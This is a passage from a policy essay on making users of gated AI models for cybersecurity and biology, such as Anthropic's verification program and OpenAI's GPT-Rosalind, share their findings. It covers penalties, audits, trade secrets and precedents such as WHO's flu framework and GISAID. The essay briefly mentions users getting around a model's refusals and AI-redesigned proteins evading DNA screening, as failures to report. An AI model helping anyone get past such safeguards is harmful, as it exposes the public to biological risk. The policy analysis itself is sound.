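The Cyber Verification Program already has milder options. Its three tiers would let Anthropic take away the most powerful uses, such as building exploits, while leaving an organisation able to investigate attacks. The program also has an automatic penalty, so nobody has to decide whether to punish an important customer. In Claude Console, Anthropic's service for software developers, an organisation that exceeds its limit on approved users in the upper tiers loses the program's special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

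A developer could treat overdue reports similarly. It might begin with a reminder, then pause the user's new scans of other people's code until the reports arrived. A user that was often late could face larger audits at its own expense and a longer wait for the next model. After that, the developer could move the user to a lower tier, and finally expel it. Before any serious penalty, the user should see the evidence and have a chance to answer it. The developer should penalize false statements more than honest mistakes, and be more lenient with users that admit fault before an audit.

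As a last step, hospitals and utilities could be required to use the model through a security firm. Anthropic lets approved firms run the model for customers and give them the finished results. A hospital that had repeatedly hidden flaws in other people's software could keep the protection the model provides, while the firm reported the flaws. The hospital would have to pay for the service, and its contract would have to let the firm report such flaws without the hospital's permission.

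There is some evidence that firms respond to sanctions. *Fool Me Twice?* (2019), which used data on breaches between 2005 and 2016, found that policies that made a breach more expensive reduced a firm's later breaches by up to 50%, depending on the policy. But it measured how often firms suffered breaches, not whether they reported what they knew. If the data came partly from firms' own notices, some of the fall could reflect firms failing to report breaches.

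### Trade secrets and privacy

The auditor does not usually need to see a consultancy's prompts, which the consultancy may object to sharing because they contain the methods it sells. A sealed document can describe the PDF flaw and how to reproduce it without including the prompts that led the model to it. If there was a dispute about what the consultancy knew, the auditor might need to see a later request for a demonstration or a patch, but that reveals much less about how the consultancy searches.

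The objection is stronger when a company scans its own code, because describing a flaw also reveals part of the code. One answer is to limit audits to open-source software. The Cyber Verification Program already lets many organisations assign access to particular workspaces, so the bank could scan public libraries in a workspace open to audit and its own systems in a private one. The bank could cheat by scanning the PDF library in the private workspace. To prevent this, software could compare the files there with public code and report to the auditor only whether they match.

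Privacy is another problem. Many customers Anthropic consulted about EFS said that any human reviewer of flagged material had to be their own employee. Some must follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Finding flaws in a PDF library seldom requires such material, so separate workspaces would again remove much of the difficulty.

If a finding does contain private information, the bank's staff could remove it before the auditor read the rest. But removing even one name changes the fingerprint, so the auditor could no longer check the document against the original string. Sealing each part of the document separately would solve this, because the bank could open the description and the discovery date while keeping a customer's name sealed.

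A large store of logs would also attract attackers, though the fingerprints would be nearly useless to a thief. If each user stored its own logs, a single break-in would expose fewer of them, and deleting them quickly would leave less to steal. But these protections also reduce what an auditor can prove. If a user holds its own logs, deletes them after 30 days and never agreed to seal its findings, the auditor has only new scans, public records and whatever the user's staff are willing to say.

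## Does the same bargain work for biology models?

A general duty to share suits biology models less well than models that find software flaws. The most dangerous biological findings can't be patched the way software can, so telling more people about them can add risk for years. The safest findings to share are often possible drugs and vaccines, which companies have strong commercial reasons to keep secret. International schemes for sharing viruses avoid some of this difficulty by asking users for vaccine doses and money instead of findings.

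### OpenAI's terms for GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind is a gated model that helps scientists search the literature, analyse genetic data and plan experiments. OpenAI launched it on 16 April 2026, nine days after Project Glasswing began. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among the first customers. OpenAI requires organisations to do legitimate research with clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users. Only American organisations could apply at first, but OpenAI opened the programme to the rest of the world in September.

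Vetting matters more here than for an ordinary model. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies on controlled access as the main safeguard. The model should still refuse requests that would help someone build a biological weapon. But it lacks the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on OpenAI's widely available models. OpenAI instead looks for misuse afterwards and can restrict or revoke access.

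None of the published conditions requires users to share what they find. In *Request access*, the application page for the preview, OpenAI asks for a way to report misconduct and a named person responsible for safety, but not for a plan to publish. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November, don't require sharing either. Organisations in the preview also had to accept separate terms, which could have included such a requirement.

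The closest thing to a sharing condition applies to users who get the model free. In May OpenAI announced sponsored access for people building defences against epidemics and biological attacks. Its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* asks applicants to explain how they will make their results available to others, and gives priority to those with a clear plan for wide sharing. It doesn't specify what happens if a team wins access and then publishes nothing. Scientific journals also ask authors for data-sharing plans, with poor results, but they usually publish the article regardless of the plan, whereas OpenAI can choose the applicants with the best plans.

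OpenAI imposes a much firmer duty on organisations that use its general models for biology. Under the contract in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, they must notify the company within 24 hours of any suspected unauthorised access, and of any misuse or breach of the terms. As a penalty, OpenAI can suspend or end their access without a refund. This duty is limited to security incidents and does not cover scientific discoveries. But the contract also lets OpenAI attach further requirements to access, so the company could add a duty to share findings without renegotiating with each customer.

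Anthropic has been slower to open its strongest models to biologists. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* said that questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model. The company was also working with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and its *Expanding support for scientists* reported that enrollment had begun.

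### A dangerous finding may have no patch

Suppose a university laboratory uses a biology model to study a flu virus and learns that a few mutations would let the virus escape existing vaccines. Like the bank that found the flaw in the PDF library, the laboratory has found a weakness. The library's maintainer can repair the flaw, and once the hospital installs the patch, the details are of little use against the hospital, but nobody can patch the human immune system in the same way.

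The closest equivalent to a software fix is a new vaccine, which takes much longer. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), one of the organisations with access to GPT-Rosalind, wants to cut this to 100 days. Even that is longer than the 90 days software makers have traditionally had to fix a flaw, and manufacturers would then have to produce the vaccine for billions of people.

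The laboratory may therefore need to keep its finding secret for years, which leaves much more time for a leak. If ten laboratories know about the mutations and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in any 90-day period, the chance of at least one leak over ten years is about 98%. If each laboratory's chance is only 0.1%, the ten-year figure is still 33%.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. If laboratories that monitor flu knew about dangerous mutations, they could watch for them, and vaccine makers could start work early. Scientists argued over this in 2011, after two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details and that only people who needed them receive them. But no system existed for deciding who those people were and sending them the details securely. The board changed its position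 after seeing revised papers, and journals published both in 2012.

A duty to share with "relevant experts" would have the same problem, because professional standing does not make someone a safe recipient. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development.

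OpenAI's policies make dangerous findings less common but cannot prevent them all. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) excludes dangerous gain-of-function research from approved uses. Such research gives a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily. A laboratory could still learn something dangerous while working on a vaccine. OpenAI also plans to publish its own general findings and methods only where this creates no "information hazards", meaning knowledge that can do harm by spreading. A duty on users to share their findings would need a similar exception, which a user might misuse to keep something secret for commercial reasons.

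### Who should receive which findings?

The table suggests recipients for four kinds of finding.

| Finding | Suitable recipients | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| A possible vaccine, drug or other protective measure | Anyone | After the finder has applied for a patent |
| A better way to detect an outbreak or a dangerous germ | Public-health laboratories, then anyone | As soon as it works, without a list of what it misses |
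| A safeguard that failed | Whoever can repair it, then anyone in general terms | Within days, and publicly after the repair |
| A change that would make a germ more dangerous | A few people who can prepare defences | Case by case, perhaps with no publication at all |

Failed safeguards are most like software flaws, because somebody can usually fix them. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, use screening software to catch customers who order dangerous genes. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers described in *Science* how it had used AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins on a computer. Screening software missed many of the new versions. The team warned the software's makers, who upgraded their products before the results were published. The upgraded software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Anyone who wants the study's sensitive data must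 apply to an independent biosecurity organisation, which checks who they are and why they need it.

This is coordinated disclosure, except that the most sensitive details stay restricted even after the repair, because the screening still misses some sequences. A sharing obligation could require the same of a GPT-Rosalind user who got a dangerous order past a screening system or found a way around the model's refusals. The user would have a few days to tell whoever could fix the problem, and could publish a general account later.

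Vaccines and drugs raise the opposite problem, since sharing them is mostly safe but expensive for the finder. Suppose a drug company uses a biology model to find a promising antiviral worth $50 million. If a year's access is worth $4 million, as in the bank's case, the company would keep the finding to itself even if it were certain to be caught, so stricter monitoring could not change its decision.

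Some of this information becomes public anyway. Patent offices normally publish applications about 18 months after filing, so a company that wants a patent has to reveal what it has invented. Companies have less reason to publish their failures. If a model proposes 200 molecules and laboratory tests rule out 195, a list of the failures could save other researchers months of work. The list might still show competitors what the company is working on, but having to publish it after a year or two would hurt the company far less than having to hand over the antiviral.

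Checking compliance would be harder in biology than in software. An auditor who doubts the bank's account of the PDF flaw can run the code and perhaps settle the question in a day. A biology model mostly produces hypotheses, and testing one may take months in a suitably equipped laboratory. So a company could truthfully say for a long time that it didn't know whether it had found anything.

### Flu viruses in return for vaccines

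Biology already has examples of making access conditional on giving something back. For decades, countries had sent samples of flu viruses to a network of laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO), and manufacturers used the samples to make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia, one of the countries worst affected by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending its samples. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, and it expected the vaccine to be too expensive for its own people.

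Indonesia's refusal made it harder for other countries to track a virus that might have caused a pandemic. After four years of negotiation, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Under it, countries agreed to share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that used them agreed to give something in return.

The framework relies on standard contracts. One covers laboratories inside the WHO network. Another covers everyone else who receives samples, including manufacturers. A company that makes vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of these six commitments:

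| | Give | Sell or license on favourable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic vaccine | Donate about 10% of production to WHO as it leaves the factory | Reserve about 10% for WHO at affordable prices |
| Antiviral drugs | Donate an agreed number of treatments | Reserve an agreed number at affordable prices |
| Technology | License it without royalties | License it to makers in developing countries on fair terms |

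Manufacturers that use the network also together pay half its running costs, a share WHO set at $28 million a year. WHO spends most of this money on helping countries prepare, for example by improving their laboratories, and keeps the rest for responding to a pandemic. By the early 2020s it had collected more than $200 million and signed contracts that it expected to provide more than 400 million doses of vaccine in a flu pandemic.

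The money has arrived, but the doses have only been promised. The world has not had a flu pandemic since 2009, so nobody knows whether manufacturers would deliver on time or whether governments would let them. India restricted exports of COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 when its own cases surged, and a company's contract with WHO would not necessarily stop a government from doing this again.

The contracts also have a gap that matters for AI. They apply to physical samples, but a company can now build a virus from its genetic sequence without receiving a sample, so it may never have to sign. Under the framework, it is easy to establish who received a sample but much harder to track sequence data, which anyone can copy.

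### The Pandemic Agreement's unfinished part

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, extends the bargain beyond flu and covers sequences as well as samples. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease available to WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that and reserve the rest at affordable prices.

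Member states left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. They had to settle what contracts users would sign, what companies would owe outside an emergency, and whether scientists would have to identify themselves before downloading a sequence. Many developing countries wanted binding contracts and a record of who used the data. Drug companies and several richer countries worried that such conditions would slow research. The agreement called for presenting the annex to the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, in May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it.

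Governments agreed on a percentage of vaccine production before they agreed on how to control access to information, which suggests that access to information was the harder issue. A developer that wanted findings in return for access to a model would be starting with that issue.

### GISAID and the problem of a single judge

GISAID, a database of virus sequences that opened in 2008, gives users access in return mostly for good conduct. It grew out of the same reluctance to share bird flu data. Contributors feared that better-equipped scientists abroad would download their sequences and publish first. GISAID therefore required users to identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and share the data only with people who had accepted the terms.

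These protections helped persuade laboratories around the world to contribute. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they uploaded more than 15 million coronavirus sequences, which scientists used to identify new variants. A user's promise can evidently encourage sharing when it protects contributors.

Enforcement has been much less successful. Anyone can check whether a paper credits a laboratory, but people can reasonably disagree about whether its authors tried hard enough to collaborate. In March 2023 an international group of scientists analysed genetic data from a Wuhan market, which Chinese researchers had uploaded. GISAID suspended the group's access, saying that it had broken the rules by publishing before the Chinese researchers. The group replied that it had offered to work with them. The following month an investigation by *Science* found that other researchers had lost access without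 a clear explanation, and raised questions about who ran the organisation.

GISAID wrote the rules, judged whether users had broken them, and controlled data that many scientists depended on. An AI developer would be in a similar position. OpenAI's biology contract allows it to take any action it thinks necessary for safety "in its sole discretion". That discretion may be sensible when someone is trying to build a weapon, because delay could be dangerous. It would be a poor way to decide whether a laboratory had shared enough of its research, particularly if the laboratory had published something unflattering about the model.

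### Asking for goods, money or work

The flu framework avoids many of these arguments because its obligations can be counted. WHO can check whether a payment has arrived without knowing about the company's research. It also doesn't have to prove that a particular vaccine came from a particular sample, because the commitment covers a share of the company's pandemic vaccine production. Not having to trace a product to its source would be useful for AI models too, since a drug may reach patients 10 to 15 years after the first discovery, and by then nobody could say how much one model had contributed.

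AI developers have less bargaining power than WHO, however. Companies that wanted samples of new flu viruses had few other places to get them, while a company that dislikes GPT-Rosalind's terms may soon be able to use a comparable model instead. A drug company is unlikely to promise a tenth of its pandemic vaccines in exchange for a year's access worth $4 million. Developers could more realistically ask for a smaller return, such as a fee that pays for disease monitoring or a promise to license a pandemic drug cheaply to manufacturers in poorer countries.

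The return should also go to somebody other than the developer, such as CEPI or WHO, because a fee paid to OpenAI would just raise the price of access. Universities would need different terms because they rarely manufacture anything, and the flu framework accordingly requires less of them than of companies. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible laboratories in October 2026. In return, a laboratory could spend a few days a year testing other people's vaccine candidates or detection methods. OpenAI's biodefence plan notes that progress in biology depends on laboratories and materials as well as ideas, so this help could be more useful than another list of hypotheses.

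The same approach may work even better for software, where maintainers are short of labour. If each of Glasswing's roughly 200 members contributed 20 days of an engineer's time a year, open-source projects would get about 4,000 days. At one flaw a day, the engineers could reproduce most of the 4,458 flaws in Anthropic's unpatched backlog, though writing the patches would take longer. Labour is also easier to check than disclosure, because maintainers would soon notice if a bank sent its least capable engineers but can't tell when it fails to report a flaw.

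Contributions such as a fee or 20 days of engineering cannot replace every duty to report. A DNA company still needs to know when its screening has failed, and the hospital still needs to know about a flaw the bank has hidden. For biology models, a developer could combine a modest contribution from every user with a strict duty to report failed safeguards to whoever can repair them. Findings that would make a germ more dangerous need a recipient chosen in advance, with secure storage and the authority to decide who else should know. Without one, a laboratory that made such a discovery would have to decide for itself whom to tell, as the flu researchers and their advisers tried to do in 2011.
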